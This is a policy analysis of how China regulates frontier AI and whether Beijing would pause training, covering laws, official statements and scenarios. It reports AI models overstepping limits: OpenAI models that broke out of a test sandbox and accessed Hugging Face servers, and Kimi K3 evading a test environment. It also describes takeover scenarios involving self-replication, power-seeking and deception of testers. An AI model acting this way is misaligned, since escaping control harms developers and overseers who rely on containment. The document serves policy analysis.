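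Research on better methods needs even less equipment and is more like tutoring. A small team can test an idea on a few dozen chips, then publish it abroad or explain it to a colleague. Beijing gained a new tool in April 2026, when MIIT and nine other agencies issued trial rules on ethics reviews for AI research (Geopolitechs, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). But the system relies mainly on institutions to review their own work. He Jiankui's experiment on embryos went undetected even though his field already had ethics rules and the work involved patients and hospitals, which an AI experiment does not.

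Beijing could issue a first order under existing law. The National Security Law provides for reviews of key technologies and of projects that affect national security, and the CAC's use of the privacy law against Didi shows how flexibly officials interpret their powers. A lasting limit on training would be harder to enforce without specific rules, because companies would need to know which training runs to report and inspectors would need the right to see company records.

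Such rules may be coming. A new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires the state to support AI while strengthening risk prevention and safety supervision, but it sets no detailed duties for companies. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but that no official draft has appeared. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed a model law that would require developers to get a permit to research or offer the riskiest kinds of AI. It would cover training directly, but it has no official status.

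On 3 November 2026 the NDRC said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could cover training as well as public use. If the eventual law includes models that a company never offers to the public, it would close the gap in Article 2 of the 2023 measures.

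## What have China's leaders said and done about losing control of AI?

A law covering AI that developers never release would help against loss of control only if officials had that danger in mind. Loss of control means an AI system acts outside human oversight in ways people cannot correct. Chinese officials and their advisers have written about keeping AI under human control since at least 2021. Their warnings have become much more explicit, but the most explicit ones are not binding.

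### How much weight does each statement carry?

The table ranks the main texts by political weight. Only the Cybersecurity Law is legally binding. A speech by Xi shows every ministry and province what he wants, though it does not bind companies. An essay in a Party journal shows what the leadership is willing to have officials read, which may not be policy.

| Text | Date | Type | On loss of control |
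|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech in Shanghai | July 2026 | Leader's speech | AI must "always remain under human control" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Leader's initiative | Almost the same phrase |
| Third Plenum decision | July 2024 | Party leadership's decision | Calls for AI safety oversight without defining the risks |
| *Qiushi* essay | November 2026 | Party journal | AI could threaten human survival |
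| Chen Yixin's essay | September 2026 | Minister's article | Not among his six risks |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | January 2026 | Binding law | Not mentioned |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Government guidelines | "Operational loss of control" |
| AI safety frameworks | September 2024 and 2025 | Technical guidance | AI could compete with humans for control |
| Ethical norms | September 2021 | Expert committee's norms | AI must always be under human control |
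| *China Daily* article | February 2026 | Newspaper opinion | Better to "slow down a bit" |

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A rule on "AI *anquan*" could be about a model escaping from its developer, a hacker stealing data or a chatbot criticizing the Party. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) translates the word as "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear.

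Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be *anquan* (safe or secure), reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's own control over the technology. Xi used the phrase in 2018, and in June 2026 People's Daily quoted it at the start of an article about AI and national security.

The surrounding text often helps show what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's top leaders, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan points out that the call appeared in a passage on disasters and public health, soon after food, drugs and biosafety, while AI-generated content was covered in a separate section. He concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public. By contrast, the "*anquan* assessments" in China's first AI regulations were meant to control what people saw online.

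Because of this ambiguity, foreign readers may mistake a censorship rule for a safety measure, or dismiss a real safety measure as censorship. The ambiguity also helps Chinese officials, because scientists worried about losing control of AI and police worried about dissent can support the same wording.

### From an ethical norm to a takeover scenario

In September 2021, an expert committee at the science ministry issued six ethical norms for AI. One was to keep AI always under human control, which the committee explained mainly as users' right to refuse an AI service, leave it or stop the system at any time.

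Some Chinese scientists were already worried about a much larger danger, that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves until they far surpassed human abilities. That year Gao Wen, who directed a major AI laboratory and had briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper warning of such an "intelligence explosion". He and his co-authors expected a catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Sheehan notes that senior academics tend to have more influence on policy in China than in the United States.

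Xi adopted the language of human control in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. A few weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration required nothing new of China, and Sheehan observes that signing it also protected China's place in international talks.

China's first official description of a possible AI takeover came in September 2024, in a safety framework that a standards committee published under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to The Straits Times, the framework does not rule out that a future AI could obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and then compete with humans for control.

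The CAC released an expanded version a year later. In the new scenario, AI first makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then gathers resources and copies itself. Such a leap might not give regulators the warning signs they could wait for if progress were gradual. The new version also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

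Both frameworks are guidance, and neither sets a level of capability at which a developer must stop training. They still go well beyond the 2021 norms, which gave users the right to switch off a chatbot, because that right does not protect against a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

### Guidelines for AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which need much less supervision than chatbots. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

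The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. The phrase seems to mean a malfunction there, such as an agent deleting files it was only supposed to read. "Loss of control" is therefore almost as ambiguous in Chinese documents as *anquan*. The same measures could help against the larger danger, since a developer who can block one kind of unauthorized action is better prepared to block another. But a user's veto wouldn't help if a model escaped during a developer's own tests, before it had any users.

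### Xi's speech and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had relaxed their safety limits to measure their full ability. The models broke out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, might hold material about the test, and gained access to its servers.

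Xinhua reported that Xi, speaking at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, called for AI to always remain under human control and for timely improvements to the measures that prevent loss of control. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Most of this was familiar, because in April 2025 he had told the Politburo to build similar monitoring and emergency systems. But a direct reference to preventing loss of control is harder to read as being about censorship or foreign suppliers.

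In the same speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's reporters added that keeping AI controllable did not mean shackling its development.

A week after the speech, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, discussed the OpenAI incident in detail. The writer cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes human control completely, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. The writer called loss of control a real risk, but insisted that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop AI. The writer blamed the incident partly on American policy, which the writer thought gave too little weight to safety.

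That explanation soon looked incomplete. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Two months later, Beijing proposed draft export controls that exempted the published version of the model.

Chinese experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. At a forum in Beijing that July, the robotics researcher Chen Xiaoping listed risks to production, public safety and people's livelihoods, along with society's poor understanding of AI, China News Service reported. Zeng Yi, who studies AI ethics and safety, said his team had identified 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models. He concluded that many risks had not yet appeared. Some of the missing patterns may never appear in models, and a test of current models cannot show whether they will.

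### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine. Caixin reproduced the opening, in which he calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. The financial site JRJ published long extracts on the risks, which he gave in this order:

| Risk | Chen's main concern |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict |
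| Cyberattacks | Models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber making attacks faster and cheaper |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies collecting data, and Chinese users giving sensitive information to foreign AI products |
| Technological imbalance | Countries with an advantage in AI restricting others' access to it |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, unclear responsibility and laws that lag behind the technology |
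| Warfare | AI that speeds up intelligence, targeting and command decisions |

Chen does not list loss of control among the risks. All but the fifth come from people who use AI against China or withhold it from China. Even when he discusses AI agents, he worries that someone could remotely take over their permissions or steal users' data.

Chen runs the country's main civilian intelligence agency, so his priorities are predictable and are weak evidence of what Xi thinks about runaway AI. The essay is better evidence of how the security services would use new powers over AI *anquan*. They would probably look first for political content and foreign connections, and an inspector trained to find those might not recognize a model deceiving its developer.

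### Beijing's reply to American calls to slow down

Chen's essay appeared while researchers at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, were warning that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing dismissed the American calls to slow down. The state-run Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War" tactic.

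Chinese officials had some reason for suspicion. If both countries stopped at the same time, American companies would keep their lead. On the day Chen's essay came out, Donald Trump played down the need to check AI development because he did not want to lose that lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Later that month he told the United Nations that he opposed controlling AI through international agreements.

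On 23 September, the Shanghai business newspaper 第一财经 published an editorial, *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), which noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models the day before. The editorial distinguished the fear of uncontrollable AI from the disorder that AI agents could bring to daily life, such as disputes over who owns data or who is liable for an agent's decisions. It compared the first fear to early anxiety about steam engines and cars, and argued that people should steer rather than brake. Unlike a car, however, an uncontrollable AI might copy itself, and people might not have earlier accidents to learn from.

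Washington and Beijing had planned to discuss AI in talks later in September. On 26 September, China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to Trump's decision to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The ministry was responding politely to a change of vocabulary and did not commit Beijing to anything.

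### The *Qiushi* essay

The most explicit warning came on 16 November, in an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*. The author, signing as Qing Yuan, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Gao and his co-authors had made a similar argument in a research paper five years earlier, but this essay presented it to officials across the country in a journal of the Party's Central Committee.

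According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some Chinese readers understand the key term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. But the reference to human survival makes a milder reading hard to support. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November, which suggests that the editors did not consider it a mistake.

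The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and the proposed remedies are modest by comparison. Qing Yuan recommends research on tools to detect risks, safety "red lines" (which the essay does not specify), early-warning systems and help for developing countries. Qing Yuan also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to start cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, though cooperation on these would do little about a model with its own goals.

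One explanation for the mismatch is that the essay is mainly about diplomacy. It appeared three days before Xi was to meet Trump, criticizes countries that impose export controls, and promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had helped set up in Shanghai that year. A danger that no country can manage alone strengthens the case for such a body. But Qing Yuan could have made that case with deepfakes and attacks on power grids, which the essay also discusses. The editors did not need to mention human extinction, so at least some people in the Party's propaganda system probably take that risk seriously.

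### "Joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Beijing published only a brief account, which, as jacquesthibs notes, adds little.

The military promise resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries can easily accept such a rule because neither wants a machine to start a war. The rule also doesn't limit how powerful a model either country trains. A limit on training would require each government to check what the other's companies were doing, and neither has announced a way to do that.

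### What companies and institutes have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the developer Zhipu (now Z.AI) became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic pledge drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and support research on frontier risks. More companies signed than in Seoul, but they did not promise to stop developing a model they could not make safe.

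China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025. It brings together universities and research centres, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and institutes under the industry ministry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself. Several of its members do, but the quality of their methods is sometimes unclear.

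The association's leaders include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Singer and colleagues think that these experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government supports them mostly because it wants a role in international discussions. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

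Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to defining when to stop. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with two thresholds for each type of danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the "red line", the framework calls for suspending its development, deployment or both. The laboratory then tested leading models for risks such as helping with weapons, copying themselves and deceiving people. None crossed a red line, though some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception.

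These thresholds are the most practical Chinese proposal for a conditional pause, but they are voluntary, and the laboratory cannot order Alibaba or DeepSeek to stop. Its state backing might make it easier for regulators to adopt its work. Its 2025 results do not cover the much more capable models of 2026.

Some companies are working toward the process that *Qiushi* warned about. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A model that helps to train its successor does not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, but it would be a good test of the promise Zhipu made in Seoul to set limits in advance.

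### No order to slow down

No published Chinese law, regulation or leader's speech is known to order developers to train frontier models more slowly. The closest the state press has come to calling for this is *Superintelligence development* (2026), a February opinion article in China Daily, an English-language newspaper aimed largely at foreigners. It says it is "better to slow down a bit" than risk an irreversible disaster. In December, a theory article in People's Daily called safe and controllable AI an important precondition for high-quality development, which leaves the pace of development open.

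China's government does not always publish its instructions. It worked mostly in private to discourage companies from buying Nvidia chips, and it could have warned developers about dangerous training runs in the same way. A private warning to a dozen companies might stay secret for months. But Chinese developers have kept releasing larger models and talking openly about automating their research, so any warning has probably not slowed them much.

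## Would regime security and growth lead Beijing to restrain frontier AI or speed it up?

China is not known to have ordered its AI developers to slow down, but it could do so if its leaders came to see advanced AI as a threat to themselves. Some expect concern for regime security, the Party's hold on power, to make Beijing stop a dangerous system, while others expect the same concern to convince the Party that it needs the most capable AI.

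### The argument for restraint

The physicist Max Tegmark makes the boldest version of this argument. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He calls the competition to build it a "suicide race", because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He expects governments to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. Applied to China, the argument runs:

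1. The Party tolerates no power in China that it cannot command.
2. An AI that was far more capable than people and beyond their control would take power from any government, including the Party.
3. Developers do not yet know how to keep such a system under control.
4. Beijing can stop its own companies, as it showed with Ant and Didi.
5. Beijing will therefore stop them before they build such a system, even if the United States does not do the same.

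Others make narrower claims. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Chinese officials have "little incentive to let autonomous machines run wild" if this threatens the Party's grip on power (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The lawyer Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, points out that developers could face personal punishment if their AI agent hacked a government agency. The threat of punishment might make them more careful without a new order from Beijing, but it would also give them a reason to hide accidents.

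Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had warned officials in Beijing that a superintelligence could threaten their rule, and that they took this seriously. The warning had no obvious effect on policy. The government was then finishing its rules on generative AI, and the final version was weaker than the draft. In Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act* (2024), the China analyst Kendra Schaefer rejects the idea that Beijing will limit its AI for fear of losing power.

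The argument is weakest at its last step. Beijing would surely forbid a system it knew to be uncontrollable, but no developer will ask permission to build one. Officials will instead see a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and believe they have managed to govern them.

### The argument for acceleration

1. The Party's rule depends on economic growth, military strength and independence from the United States.
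2. Its leaders expect AI to improve all three.
3. American companies will keep developing AI, so China would fall behind if it stopped.
4. Past crackdowns spared strategic industries and eased when growth fell.
5. Beijing will therefore speed up AI development and manage the dangers with censorship, standards and inspections.

The second premise has good support. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan calls AI "far and away the technology they care the most about" and says Xi sees it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia described AI as a "core sovereignty capability", according to *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026).

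The fourth premise is weaker. Beijing held back nuclear power for years after Fukushima, even though it was a strategic industry. Regulators also became stricter with platform companies in 2026 despite slow growth, which fits poorly with the cycle that Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*.

### How dangerous would AI have to be?

The two arguments disagree most about whether Beijing would gain by stopping alone. A simple calculation with invented values shows what this depends on.

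| Outcome | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|
| China builds AGI first and controls it | +10 |
| The United States builds it first and controls it | −10 |
| Nobody builds it | 0 |
| Either country builds it and loses control | −100 |

Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds AGI loses control of it. If the United States had stopped for good, building AGI would be worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* to Beijing. This is positive only if *p* is below about 9%.

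If the United States continues, stopping no longer protects China from an American accident, so stopping is worth −100*p* − 10(1 − *p*). If China competes instead and has an even chance of finishing first, the expected gain from winning the race cancels the expected loss from losing it. Competing is then worth −100*p*, which is better than stopping for any *p* below 1.

That changes if competition makes both countries careless. If the danger from the Americans alone is 10%, stopping is worth −19, so competing is worse only if it raises the total danger above 19%. To prefer stopping, Beijing would have to believe that its own programme nearly doubled the risk.

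Sheehan told Thompson that this dilemma is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage", such as the ability to disable American nuclear weapons. If winning or losing the race were worth only 2 points instead of 10, competing would be worse than holding back once it raised the danger from 10% to about 12%. Leaders who doubt AGI's military value therefore have more reason to hold back, though they may also doubt that it is dangerous.

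### Control and speed inside the bureaucracy

Channing Lee thinks many Americans misunderstand the Chinese debate. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), published by the American think tank SCSP, Lee describes the American debate as one between safety and speed, over how fast models should improve compared with developers' ability to test and secure them. Lee sees the main tension in China as one between control and speed. The Party wants people to adopt AI quickly, but does not want this to weaken its command over information, data and social order.

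Lee puts the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and the NDRC and MIIT, which are central to the "AI+" initiative, on the side of speed. Local officials who want to build data centres add to the pressure for speed. A smaller community, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics, studies the risks of frontier models but has much less authority.

If this is right, a victory for the control side might not slow the development of more capable models. The security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter rules on data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology.

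Lee acknowledges that the two sides overlap. MIIT helped issue the rules on labelling AI content, and the CAC supervises the body that writes China's AI safety framework. The NDRC blocked the sale of Manus and said in November that China would speed up AI legislation, neither of which fits its role as a promoter of faster AI development. The division is probably a good guide to what each agency worries about, but of little use for predicting what it would do if Xi gave a clear order.

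### Would the leaders recognize the danger in time?

CNA reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Sheehan says that Americans interpret every safety incident as a sign of how close AGI is, while China's political leaders do not. Chinese company leaders may be only slightly more worried, and jacquesthibs has the impression that their companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in AI far beyond human ability, the kind the argument for restraint is about.

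Warnings about AI may also have trouble reaching China's leaders. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". Employees of Anthropic have publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, but a Chinese engineer would risk much more by doing so. According to Zhang, bad news about the platform companies reached the leadership slowly for similar reasons.

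Chinese companies have published little safety information that could alert officials. An analysis cited by Thorbecke found that only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. This is starting to change. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of frontier risks, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether V4-Pro could escape human control. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of the abilities a model would need to escape human control.

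Being behind the United States could give Beijing some warning, because it can watch American accidents first. But Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up so that they can "also feel the risks", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security, an attitude that would not lead them to stop early either.

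### What would "control" cover?

Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI. Chinese developers usually worry less about a future model's abilities than about politically sensitive content, which can endanger their business immediately. A model could answer all of the required test questions acceptably and still be able to break into a server.

In a passage of his essay that Hengesbaugh quotes in translation, Chen calls for faster work on special laws covering AI research and development as well as use. But the problems he names are algorithm security, data protection, ethics and privacy. Such laws could give officials power over training without requiring them to look for dangerous abilities.

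Military projects are even less likely to be covered by a pause. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the civilian ministries that regulate AI. In 2019, China made "intelligentization", its term for using AI and related technologies in warfare, a formal military goal. Lee finds little sign in public military doctrine that anyone is arguing for restraint. The armed forces could also keep using published civilian models during a pause. A civilian halt would still slow them if they depend on Alibaba or DeepSeek for better models, but outsiders do not know how much they depend on these companies.

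### Four scenarios

Each percentage is a rough judgement of the chance that Beijing would order a stop to large civilian training runs within a year of the event. The judgements are based on how Beijing has treated other industries, because none of these events has happened with AI.

| Scenario | Likeliest response | Duration | Chance of a stop to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible accident in China | Inspections and a freeze on similar new products | Three months to a year | 25% |
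| Expert warnings without an accident | Research, testing rules and standards | Years to introduce, then lasting | 5% |
| AI threatens the Party's hold on information | Suspended services and stricter censorship | Suspensions for weeks or months, rules permanent | 10% |
| The United States slows down and asks China to match it | Negotiations while Chinese companies catch up | As long as both sides comply | 20% |

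### A visible accident in China

Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company disrupted payments and hospitals in several cities. Beijing might first shut the agent down, black out the internet and detain those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). The government has imposed a regional blackout before, blocking most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots there in 2009. A national blackout would do far more economic damage, and it would not stop copies of the agent running abroad.

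The company's service would probably go offline within hours. In all four cases where an accident or scandal led Beijing to hold back a technology, Beijing issued its main order within three weeks. Officials would therefore soon order inspections and stop registering similar agents, while most existing services continued. They have partly prepared for such an event, since the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

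The freeze would probably last longer than a few weeks but less than the four years of the nuclear pause. Nuclear plants take so long to build that the pause did little harm at first, whereas AI companies would complain within months that they were falling behind. Officials are less likely to stop training, because developers don't need a permit for it that officials could withhold. A stop would become more likely if the model had clearly escaped during training or testing. Widespread use would make even a freeze on products harder, as it did with driver-assistance systems after the Xiaomi crash.

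There is good evidence for a partial freeze after a publicly visible accident, but much less about training, because Beijing has never regulated training separately.

### Expert warnings without an accident

China's climate policy shows how expert warnings can gradually change its leaders' minds. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) describes how Beijing long resisted foreign demands to cut emissions, while some Chinese commentators called climate change a Western plot to hold the country back. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying the effects on China. Their 2006 report found that climate change was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

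But the climate case also shows how slowly a government can move from accepting a risk to restraining itself. In 2007, a year after the report, President Hu Jintao still said that rich countries should cut emissions first and that development was the priority for poorer ones. Clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan only in 2011. Even then, Beijing was mainly building new industries, which also reduced its dependence on imported oil and gas. China's emissions rose by more than half in the 15 years after the report. A pause in AI would require Beijing to give something up much sooner.

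The most likely response is therefore more of what Beijing is already doing. Its third AI safety framework, released in September 2026, warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and that its possible escape from human control needs attention. Officials could turn such guidance into compulsory tests within a year or two. Such rules might outlast an emergency freeze, because agencies would have time to train inspectors and companies would have time to adapt.

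Beijing is unlikely to pause frontier AI because of warnings alone. The State Council kept approving reactors after its own researchers warned it in January 2011, but stopped within days of the Fukushima accident. The main uncertainty is that an internal AI test could frighten the leaders as much as an accident would, and the public might never hear about it.

### AI that threatens the Party's hold on information

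Beijing would probably act fastest and most broadly if AI helped people organize against the Party or spread forbidden news that censors could not stop. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Chen's essay put threats to social stability first. The CAC could suspend several public chatbots on the same day and let each return once its developer had improved the filters.

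The response might extend to published weights, because people can retrain a downloaded model to discuss banned subjects. Officials could order Chinese websites to remove the weights and use export licensing to stop new releases. That would be a larger change, since open models have helped Chinese companies win users abroad.

Developers would probably keep training, as they did under the 2023 chatbot rules, because better models are useful for censorship and surveillance. That could change if more capable models proved consistently harder to censor. Leaders would then have the incentive to limit capability that Tegmark attributes to them, but out of fear of dissent rather than extinction.

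Beijing would very likely respond quickly, because it has controlled information consistently through both strict and lenient periods. But a quick response would do little to prevent loss of control.

### A matching American slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need Chinese cooperation. Su said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, The News International reported. The American and Chinese governments agreed that month to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to SCSP, but neither agreed to slow down. Before the talks, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

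Beijing has therefore never had to respond to a real American pause. If Washington stopped its developers first, it would remove the third premise of the argument for acceleration, but it would also give China a chance to overtake the United States. In the calculation above, Beijing would take that chance if it thought the danger was below 9%, and nothing suggests that its leaders think it is higher.

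China's record on nuclear testing offers a precedent. The United States carried out its last test in 1992. China kept testing until July 1996, apparently to finish developing newer warheads, and signed the treaty banning tests that September. It might agree to limit AI training after its companies had caught up, or in return for access to American chips. Such a limit would be harder to verify than a test ban, because seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, whereas each country would need inspectors to check the other's data centres.

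Chinese development would slow somewhat even without an agreement, because fast followers would have fewer new American methods to copy. The incident channel would probably not help much with enforcement. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon incident. This is the least certain of the four scenarios, because it depends heavily on what Washington offers and whether each side can check the other.

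### What would change these estimates

A licence requirement for large training runs would have the largest effect on whether an accident would stop training. Beijing has found it easy to withhold permits in other industries, so the requirement might raise the chance of a halt from 25% to more than half. A law covering models kept inside companies would have a smaller effect unless it also gave inspectors the right to see training records.

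Officials could also block a finished model because of what it can do. Alibaba has kept its more powerful flagship model closed, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but companies can have commercial reasons for such choices. If officials stopped the release of a model with no political or foreign connection because it had deceived its testers or copied itself, that would be strong evidence that "control" covers capable systems. The evidence would be stronger still if the Central Military Commission accepted the same tests for its own projects.

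Restraint would look less likely if Beijing responded to a serious accident only with censorship, or if it funded models that train their successors and set no rule about when to stop.
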